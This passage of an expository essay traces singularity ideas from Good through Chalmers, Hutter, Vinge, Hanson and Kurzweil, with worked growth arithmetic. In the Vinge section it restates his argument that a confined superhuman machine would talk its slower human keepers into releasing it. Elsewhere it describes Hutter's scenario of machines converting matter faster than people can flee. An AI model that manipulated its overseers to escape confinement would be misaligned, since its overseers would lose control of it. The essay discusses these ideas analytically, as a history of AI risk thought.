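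The proviso is also hard to square with the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good never properly argued for this claim. He came closest when he remarked that machines might solve the problems they caused, along with those "created by microbes and men". He also tried to estimate the machine's value. One economist had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". At that value, even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify spending 100 million pounds. But he admitted that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. If the sign is negative, the same multiplication gives a small chance of disaster an equally large expected loss.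 According to Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in a private note in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

Good also changed his predicted dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good as a forecaster but not against his argument about what would happen after someone built one.

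Good did not use the word "singularity" in the 1965 paper or in the versions of 1959 and 1962, and he did not appeal to the acceleration of history. He expected computers to become faster, and in 1962 he thought that work on artificial intelligence would "expand exponentially" for about eight years, but these were reasons to expect the first machine that could design a better one soon. The explosion would begin whenever that machine arrived, even if technology had stood still for the previous century. Technology could also accelerate for a century without producing such a machine. Good's explosion is therefore a different idea from the acceleration in Ulam's sentence, which does not mention such machines.

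### Ten per cent better each time

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's three sentences into a full argument in 2010. He used "AI" for machine intelligence at or above human level, "AI+" for intelligence greater than the cleverest human's, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something prevents one of these steps, such as a disaster or a decision not to go on.

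The intelligence explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose people build a machine that is slightly more intelligent than they are and also better at designing machines. It can design a better machine than any they can design, and since they designed it, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and so on. To show that these improvements add up to something large, Chalmers used a proportionality premise: a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

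If every machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the tenth generation is 2.6 times as intelligent as the starting point, the fiftieth is 117 times and the hundredth nearly 14,000 times. There is no upper limit. Now suppose the gains halve, so that they are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, exactly as Good required, but the total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

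The first four generations reach 1.20 times the starting level. All later generations together add about another 1%, so self-improvement can continue forever and still end up only 21% above the start.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, raised the objection of diminishing returns in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). In his experience, AI systems usually improve quickly while gains are easy to find, and then become very hard to improve. Chalmers had already considered diminishing returns and thought the opposite more likely. Even among humans, he argued, a modest difference in ability can make an enormous difference to what people design. He compared Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing of the kind. The example shows that design ability need not rise in proportion to intelligence, but it compares two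 people at a time when the computer was there to be invented, so it does not show that the next invention would be as easy to find. Walsh's evidence was also limited, since he relied on a general impression of past AI projects. Economists have measured the returns to research, and the philosopher David Thorstad has used such measurements against Good's argument.

Another case lies between steady gains and halving gains. If successive generations improve intelligence by 10%, 10/2%, 10/3%, 10/4% and so on, the total again has no upper limit, but intelligence takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold. Proving that intelligence can rise without limit is therefore not enough to establish an explosion.

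These calculations assume that "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, examines this assumption in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His formal measure averages an agent's expected performance over all environments, giving more weight to simpler ones, and ranges from 0 to 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run. On this scale, intelligence can approach a maximum but cannot grow to infinity.

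Hutter then shows that a simple change of scale makes the limit disappear. If I is the original score, the alternative measure 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as I approaches 1. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 is a 10% gain on the original scale but a tenfold gain, from 10 to 100, on the new one. The machines and their behaviour are the same in both cases. Adams's law had a similar defect, since its end date depended on whether he counted in years or months.

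Chalmers partly avoided the difficulty by leaving intelligence undefined. As Hutter summarises it, he argued that certain cognitive capacities correlate with intelligence and might explode. This helps provided the capacity has a natural unit, as computer speed and the duration of a research project do. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of the intelligence scale, though he cannot rule it out. If they are far below it, machines could far surpass them even though a maximum exists.

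### From generations to years

Good's argument includes no estimate of how long each generation of machines would last, which could be a day or a century. Chalmers added "soon after" to the steps of his argument, meaning within decades, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) included speed in their definition of an intelligence explosion, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity. In both cases, the speed still needs a separate argument.

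The table shows how much depends on it. In every row, each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, and the first generation takes one year.

| Length of later generations | Years to reach 2 times the start | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks in proportion as intelligence rises | 5.5 | 9.9 | 10.99 |
| Stays at one year | 7.3 | 24.2 | 72.5 |
| Grows in proportion as intelligence rises | 10 | 90 | 9,990 |

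Good's premises can hold whether growth is hyperbolic, exponential or linear, depending on how long each design takes. If more intelligent machines finish their designs proportionally faster, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after 11 years. If every design takes a year, growth is exponential. If better machines are so much more complicated that each takes 10% longer to design than the last, intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

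### Researchers on faster computers

In 1985, Solomonoff gave the first detailed argument about timing. He supposed that machines would join the researchers who improve computers. As computers became cheaper, a fixed budget would buy an ever larger artificial research community, which would improve computers faster. In his equations, growth became infinite at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point".

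Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, put a simpler version into a few lines in 1996, which Hutter quotes. Computing speed, Yudkowsky observed, doubles every two years. He took this to mean every two years of work, and asked what happens when the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers they design. Two years after machines reach human ability, their speed doubles. They now do two years' work in one year, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on:

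2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After t years the speed is 4/(4 − t) times its starting value, which is the hyperbolic curve with ε = 1. This is a speed explosion, and unlike Good's intelligence explosion, it doesn't require the researchers to become cleverer. Hutter points out that, on this argument, Moore's law itself implies that the regular doubling of computing power will break down by accelerating, whereas people normally ask when it will slow down.

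The result depends on everything speeding up together. Suppose a factory needs half a year to build the new computers after each design is finished, however fast the designers think. The rounds then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 0.75 years and so on, and never less than half a year. Their sum has no limit, so there is no finite date by which all the rounds are complete.

| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Date, research only | Date with half a year of manufacture per round |
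|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 3.996 years | 9 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4 years, less two minutes | 14 years |

After four years, when Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity, the computers with the factory delay have doubled in speed only twice. In the long run their growth becomes exponential, with one doubling every half-year. That is still very fast, a fourfold rise every year, but it has no singularity in the mathematical sense. The factory is a bottleneck, a step that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the whole process. Faster machines might design faster factories, but speed would reach infinity at a finite date only if the factory time kept shrinking towards zero, quickly enough for all the delays to have a finite sum.

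Yudkowsky's series also assumes that two years of work always produce another doubling. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels out the researchers' extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. If the work grows by half each time, the rounds take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If the work triples, each round is longer than the one before. The series therefore still reaches a finite date under diminishing returns, provided the work per doubling grows by a factor of less than two each time.

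Hutter thinks that physical laws probably rule out infinite computation in finite time. But he adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still come close enough to a singularity for most purposes. If the limit is a million times the starting speed, reaching it takes four years in the table without the factory delay and 14 years with it.

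### A fast dog is still a dog

Walsh also objects that people confuse speed with intelligence. A dog whose brain ran a million times faster would still not play chess. He is right that a speed explosion is not an intelligence explosion, and Hutter agrees that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster.

But the researchers in the speed argument start with human ability, not a dog's. Humans have produced mathematics, medicine and computers over centuries without any great change in their brains, so a million years of human research done in one year would have very different results from a million years of a dog's thinking. The objection is stronger against the claim that faster hardware would make an unintelligent program intelligent. Hutter gives a technical reason for caution about that claim: many AI programs produce better answers when they have more time, but on realistic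 learning problems they usually stop improving before they reach the best answer.

Speed also has a drawback that is missing from Walsh's dog example. Hutter considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings stay the same. It has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve, but it receives less new information per hour of its own thinking. A researcher running a million times faster than a human would wait half a million subjective years for the factory in the example above. It could do a great deal of theory in that time, but without the results of the next experiment.

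### Watching from outside and living inside

Hutter also asked who would notice an explosion. He imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world and compared their experience with that of people watching from outside.

If extra computing power speeds up a whole virtual world evenly, its inhabitants think faster, but everything around them speeds up by the same factor. They notice no change unless they can observe the real world, which seems to slow down. If the speed-up follows a hyperbola, they experience an endless future within a finite stretch of real time, and the outside world appears to come to a halt. Their intelligence need not change at all. Hutter argues that using the extra power to create more inhabitants would not help them as individuals either. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, but larger groups do not reliably make better decisions.

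Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the programs improve their own algorithms. He gives little argument for this strong claim. Good expected his machine to design one that was more economical as well as larger, and a program that does the same work with a tenth of the computation in effect runs on a computer ten times as fast.

Outside observers would see different things depending on where the new computing power comes from. Hutter describes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever better computer. People could at first record events in the virtual world and replay them slowly, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their instruments would be too slow to record them. Hutter expects the activity to look like random noise in the end, because an efficient society would compress its information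 and perfectly compressed information has no visible pattern. He concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, and asks whether one has really happened if neither the participants nor the onlookers experience it.

Whether people would recognize an intelligence explosion among programs depends on what the programs do for them. If a society of programs kept to itself, outsiders might see only a computer giving off heat and producing what looked like noise. But in 1962 Good defined the explosion by its effect on science, with medicine making giant strides every month. People could recognize that kind of explosion, because they can tell that a drug works without understanding the mind that designed it.

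The other possibility is an outward explosion, in which the machines turn more and more matter into computers. Hutter thinks people would notice this, because they would be competing with the machines for resources and would probably have to flee. He expects that the machines would eventually spread too fast for anyone to escape.

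## How Vinge joined the two ideas

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) joined Good's intelligence explosion to the acceleration of history that Ulam had described. Ulam's sentence did not mention machines, and Good's argument had not relied on history accelerating. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He had published science fiction since 1965, and he came to the Singularity through a problem he had met in writing it.

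According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), an essay on a personal blog, Vinge's first story was about a person whose intelligence a computer had enhanced. He put it aside and wrote "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), about a chimpanzee with the same enhancement. When he later tried to sell the first story, the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can imagine a mind less clever than his own, such as an enhanced chimpanzee's, but Campbell thought no author could imagine a superhuman one.

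### From a panel in 1982 to *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, as he recalled in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. It had occurred to him that things would be very different soon after anyone built a machine as intelligent as a human, and that they would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He turned this idea into a 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a magazine of science and science fiction. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach a kind of singularity, a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

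Vinge's metaphor comes from general relativity and combines two features of black holes. At the centre of a black hole, the theory's equations give infinite density, so physicists cannot use them there. An essay from the Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down" at this point. The event horizon, a boundary some way out from the centre, lets no light escape, so outsiders cannot see inside.

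Vinge later explained that by "singularity" he had meant a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. He did not claim that anything became infinite, and agreed that the word's greatest weakness was that it suggested this. His Singularity is therefore not a finite-time singularity. It also does not seem to come from Ulam. In the 2001 interview, Vinge mentioned Ulam's obituary only in connection with his search for precursors for a talk that NASA had asked him to give in about 1993.

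Vinge also complained in the column that the singularity was spoiling science fiction. He said that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He used a similar device in *The Peace War* (1984), which takes place after a catastrophe. In its sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), he avoided the problem differently. Some of the characters have spent long periods in "bobbles", fields inside which no time passes. They come out after 2250 and find the cities in ruins and everyone else gone.

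By the early twenty-third century, one group in the novel, slightly more intelligent than ordinary humans, had learned to distil antimatter from the sun and begun a time machine. Another group, from only two years later, was slightly more intelligent than the first and found these projects boring. Vinge hints that the rest of humanity became superhuman and left, but he never confirms it. He could write about the Singularity because his characters had missed it. The *Omni* column is three years older than the novel, although an essay in the online magazine Reactor says that he came up with the idea in the novel.

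### The argument of 1993

Vinge gave the full argument in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He began with the acceleration of technology, which he called the central feature of the century, and said it was about to produce entities with greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge 1993, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*).

Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People and computers might become so closely connected that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain.

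Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but extra routes raise the chance of success only if some can succeed when others fail. If each of the four had a 30% chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76%. But Vinge himself said that the first three depend largely on better hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be two routes, and the chance would fall to 51%.

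Good had considered only machines. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, would very likely be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building machines alone, because humans already have the abilities that are hardest to develop. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and thought the internet might lead to the Singularity before anything else did. He had also hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure, because amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite".

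Vinge based the date on computer hardware, which had improved at an "amazingly steady" rate for decades. Nobody knew how much more improvement was needed. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 at which a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which might make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computers doubled in power every two years, they would close a gap of a thousand by 2012 and a gap of ten billion by 2058. Vinge also expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. The hardware trend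 could therefore suggest an earliest date, but not when someone would solve the software problem.

Vinge then brought in Good's loop. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would make progress much faster, including progress in creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He quoted Good's three sentences and said that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway". He also explained why the process would be fast, which Good had not done. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, while people can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would bring another jump of the same kind. He thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers, and that the "Post-Human era" might begin within a month or two of that step, or even a day or two.

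Vinge thought that this would take more than speed. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman and a better kind of mind "strongly" superhuman. He doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed through a thousand years of life would produce any human insight. Walsh used the same example 23 years later. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he based his best guesses about the new era on it.

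### Why nobody would stop

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that the work would go on even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Von Neumann had also rejected bans, though he stressed other reasons.

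Vinge thought that competition would defeat safety measures too. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. In five minutes of the masters' time, the prisoner would have almost ten years to think of "helpful advice" that led to his release. The builders could instead give the machine rules, but Vinge argued that strict rules would make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous one.

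His argument is convincing for small steps. A faster chip benefits whoever has it, and it is hard to say which improvement should be forbidden. The argument is weaker for the final step because Vinge also insisted that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, the first country to build one would gain no lasting advantage. A government that believed this would have no reason to build the machine, whatever its rivals did.

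The race would continue only if some competitors doubted the danger, hoped to control the machine, or could not tell which step was the last. Some probably would, but they could change their minds, and Vinge did not show that they wouldn't. His one example of a ban came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. In 1998 he imagined two states with military programmes, each convinced that whoever achieved superhuman intelligence first would win for good. They would spy on each other, and the race would end in a few hours in which both took very big risks. He thought this might be "a real extinction event".

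### A new subject for von Neumann's word

Vinge knew that he was using the word "singularity" differently from von Neumann. After quoting Ulam, he wrote of von Neumann that "it appears he is thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge himself wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

Vinge replaced Ulam's subject, which was technology and the way people live, with the arrival of a new kind of mind. If cheap energy, climate control and nuclear weapons had made nation states impossible by 1980, human affairs as von Neumann knew them would have ended. But if nobody alive was cleverer than von Neumann had been, this would not have been a Singularity in Vinge's sense.

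Vinge even expected normal progress to stop if it did not produce superhuman minds, leaving people with a glut of "technical riches, never properly absorbed". Here he cited the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a golden age. In Vinge's argument, then, acceleration only has to last until someone creates the first superhuman mind. After that, the improvement of intelligence drives progress.

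In the 2001 interview Vinge still distinguished the two ideas, but he said that von Neumann had also expected technology to make the situation unknowable. Ulam had written instead that human affairs could not continue, so Vinge's paraphrase makes von Neumann's remark sound closer to Vinge's own idea than it was.

### Three claims that can come apart

The combined idea is that technological progress accelerates, machines improve machines, and humans cannot predict what follows. Each of these claims can be true even if the other two are false.

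Henry Adams's ocean steamers show acceleration without an intelligence explosion, since no steamer designed the next one. Their power doubled regularly, which made future ships easier to predict. Vinge relied on the same kind of regularity when he used the hardware trend to estimate when the Singularity would happen.

Progress can slow even when machines improve machines, as in the series whose gains halve with each generation. Anyone who knows that rule can calculate in advance the limit that the series approaches.

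The future can also be unpredictable without fast progress or intelligent machines. Technology was changing slowly in 1340, but Europeans could not foresee the Black Death, a bacterial disease that arrived in 1347 and killed a large part of the population within a few years.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to critique Vinge's version, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen commented, and Vinge answered them. Good and Stent were invited but did not take part. For two weeks in September, anyone could then join the debate on the email list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

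One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguished between very fast change, superintelligence and unpredictability. He asked whether the first two without the third would count as a singularity. Vinge replied by reducing his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. He called very fast change only a plausible side effect.

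Hanson thought the timing was the most radical part of Vinge's claim and needed its own argument. Most people would agree that superhuman machines might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge suggested it could happen within a few years. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about this on the email list. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although brains had not become faster, while computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower to matter. Hanson answered that even once computers dominated, the existing trend gave a doubling only about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

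Finney's point explains why there was little effect before 1998, but not how large the later effect would be. Vinge's analogy with natural selection does not show this either, since it gives no figure for how much progress speeds up when thinking does. Hanson eventually gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

### How far a lesser mind can foresee a greater one

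The commentators attacked Vinge's claim of a prediction horizon more often than any other. He had put it most strongly in a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, when he said that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". His reason was that people would no longer be the ones inventing. If they could foresee everything a superhuman designer would invent, they could invent it themselves, and the designer would not be superhuman.

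The argument holds for particular inventions but not for everything about the outcome. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program cannot predict its moves but can be very confident that it will win. Vinge made the same kind of prediction when he argued that a confined machine's advice would get it free, though he did not know what that advice would be.

The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in the symposium that a prediction need not be certain. We only need reason to think some futures more likely than others, and physics already rules some out. A superhuman machine could probably not send signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics would prevent it from copying an unknown quantum state. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that no intelligence could reach. But physical limits leave an enormous range of outcomes open and do not settle whether people would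 survive.

Bostrom went further and argued that people could predict some of what superintelligent machines would do. He was fairly confident that they would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several of them competed, economics would help to explain their behaviour. Above all, their creators would choose their values, and the machines' technology would be advanced enough for those values to shape the world. Someone who knew the values of their likely creators could therefore list a fairly small number of possible futures.

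Bostrom admitted that his argument assumes the creators make no serious mistake. That is a large assumption, because a machine with unintended values could lead to a future not on the list. He also admitted that people might know a machine's goal without knowing what would best achieve it. Still, his argument shows that greater intelligence does not by itself make a mind's aims unknowable.

Hanson questioned Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish, which was meant to show how little people would understand. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans crossed that line when they acquired language, and groups of people already manage systems that are too complicated for any one member. He therefore expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, as it always has, with no point at which foresight suddenly fails. Vinge answered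 that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still felt that the strong version was right, but over the previous five to ten years he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with everything underneath supplying extraordinarily good intuition.

Finney argued that people could make limited predictions about superhuman machines even if they were like insects in comparison. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, while lice and cockroaches thrive around them. These insects cannot follow human thoughts, but they respond correctly to the few things about humans that matter to them. However, evolution shaped those responses over many generations, as insects that responded badly died, and it did not prepare the survivors for insecticide. People would have no such period of adaptation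 before meeting superhuman machines, and they might meet them only once.

Bostrom noted that complete unpredictability would also leave people no reason to steer towards a good singularity, because they could not tell how their actions would affect the result. Yet in 1993 Vinge had written that people had the freedom "to establish initial conditions" and make things happen in less harmful ways, even if they might not know how best to do so. That advice makes sense only under the milder claim that superhuman progress would be harder to understand than past progress.

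### The forecast in December 2026

The 1993 paper contains two dated forecasts. The abstract says that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the main text, Vinge gives specific years for the creation of greater than human intelligence, writing that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He did so because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years.

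The first forecast expired in March 2023, a year before Vinge died. Nobody had created a superhuman intelligence by then, so the forecast can be right only if the means already existed and nobody had yet used them successfully. The second forecast correctly ruled out the event before 2005 and, as of December 2026, has four years left. AI systems now do better than people at many tasks, but there is no general agreement that any of them is more intelligent than humans overall, and the human era has not ended. Even if the event happens by 2030, it would confirm only the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and the runaway and the prediction horizon would each need separate evidence.

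Vinge was less certain than his famous opening suggests. When he ranked the possible outcomes for Finney and colleagues in September 1998, he put a very rapid transition first. His second was that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage complicated software. He had illustrated this problem with a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear improvement in software.

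He also suggested how to tell whether the Singularity was coming. If programmers kept building systems by conventional engineering, he would bet on Murphy's law and against the Singularity. If the most powerful systems began to look biological and were no longer fully deterministic, the Singularity was probably on its way, and he thought this might be visible in ten or fifteen years. The leading AI systems of 2026 fit the second description fairly well, because they are large neural networks that developers train on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

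## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge needed acceleration to last only until someone created the first superhuman mind. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early reading machines for the blind and later worked at Google, uses acceleration to explain the superhuman mind as well. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats life, human technology and AI as stages of one process that has been speeding up since the first cells. Kurzweil regards Good's loop, in which scientists use their intelligence to become more intelligent, as the latest example of how evolution has always used the results of one stage to produce the next.

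In Kurzweil's account, accelerating progress leads to the Singularity, so anyone who knows the curve can work out the date. Good's intelligence explosion can't be forecast this way, because it starts when someone builds the first ultraintelligent machine, and no historical trend shows when that will happen.

### A cascade of S-curves

Kurzweil calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, which levels off as the method runs out of potential. Engineers then develop another method with the better tools that the old one made possible, so it arrives sooner and improves faster. In a short version of the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil gave the example of the first computers, which people designed on paper and assembled by hand. Later engineers used computer workstations, which worked out many details of the next generation. More effective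 technology also attracts more money, which Kurzweil counts as a second feedback loop.

His main evidence comes from computing. *Technological singularity* notes that Moravec had already extended the growth curve back to machines older than the integrated circuit. Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by their speed per $1,000. They belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

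A cascade of S-curves can produce almost any kind of growth, depending on how long each curve lasts. Suppose every paradigm multiplies computing power by 1,000. If each lasts 30 years, growth is exponential in the long run. If the nth paradigm lasts 30/n years (30, 15, 10, 7.5 and so on), growth is double exponential. If the first lasts 30 years and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 60 years, and growth reaches a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil estimated that the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade, which fits double exponential growth.

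Kurzweil also concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives that figure. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000 years. The difference hardly matters, because nobody has defined a year of progress precisely enough to distinguish the two totals.

### Knowledge and computing power

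Kurzweil's mathematical model has two main quantities. V is computing power per dollar and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = cW

where c is a constant. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, and so does computing power.

This was too slow for his data, in which the doubling time itself had shrunk. He therefore added spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at a rate g. If N starts at 1, the equation becomes

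dW/dt = c e^(gt) W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. Starting from W0, the solution is

W = W0 exp[(c/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

Kurzweil's assumptions imply double exponential growth, as he says, but his algebra gives a different result. The exponent in his printed solution grows only as t², so the growth rate rises linearly.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) started from a stronger assumption, that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. A better circuit might double the number of components in a given space, and a better design might double the computing each component does. Every addition to knowledge (W) then multiplies computing power (V), which he wrote as V = e^W.

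If people add knowledge at a steady pace, this gives an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows at a rate equal to V, and computing power becomes V = −1/t, which goes to infinity as t approaches zero from below. Moravec considered a mixture the most realistic, with people working at a steady pace and computers gradually overtaking them:

dW/dt = 1 + V

Moravec's mixed model also reaches infinity at a finite date, but with little warning. Suppose people alone would double computing power every two years. Ten years before the singularity, the model's computing power is only 3% above that trend. Two years before, it is twice the trend, and one month before, about 35 times. A long record of steady exponential growth therefore neither rules out such a singularity nor shows that one is coming.

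Moravec thought V = e^W was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He was surprised by how far he could weaken the assumption and still get a singularity. If V = W, growth is only exponential. If V = W², which would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge, there is a singularity. He could not solve the cases in between until *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), where he found that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. This agrees with the rule for ε, since an exponent barely above 1 only postpones the date.

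| Computing power V | Growth of knowledge W | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to W (Kurzweil) | Proportional to V | Exponential |
| Proportional to W (Kurzweil) | Proportional to V times spending, which grows exponentially on its own | Double exponential |
| e^W (Moravec) | Constant | Exponential |
| e^W (Moravec) | Equal to V, or to 1 + V | Infinite at a finite date |
| W² (Moravec) | Equal to 1 + V | Infinite at a finite date |

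Kurzweil's description of his law implies faster growth than his equations do. He wrote that a technology attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective, but in his model spending depends only on time. If spending rose with even a small power of V, knowledge would grow at a rate more than proportional to its level and become infinite at a finite date. He also called it conservative to make V proportional to W, since innovations usually multiply V rather than add to it. Moravec assumed this multiplication, which also leads to a singularity when computers do the research. Kurzweil's equations produce a smooth curve only because they leave out both effects.

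All these models assume that a given amount of computing keeps producing knowledge at the same rate. In the email thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that diminishing returns would set in and that larger numbers of computers and people would be harder to coordinate. Another participant answered that the more serious problem with such exercises was the attempt to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

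### The dates 2029 and 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting people to merge with machines and so multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. It traces the term "Singularity" to a function that approaches infinity, in this case the rate of progress.

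But Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that mathematically there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates would remain finite. Progress would look infinitely fast only to people with today's limited minds, and people would gradually enhance their minds.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity comes from a level of capability that he chose. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, his estimate for all human brains together. A trillion dollars a year would then buy a billion times that capacity. The growth curve has no special feature at that point. If he had chosen a million times the capacity of all human brains instead, his 2001 growth formula would put the date about seven years earlier.

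Kurzweil's shorter-term forecasts give some idea of how well his method works. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010. The Chinese machine Tianhe-2 was the first to exceed that speed on the standard test, in 2013, only three years later than he expected. His product forecasts were less accurate. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he forecast that computers would "disappear" by 2009, with glasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto the retina, but many people were buying their first smartphone that year.

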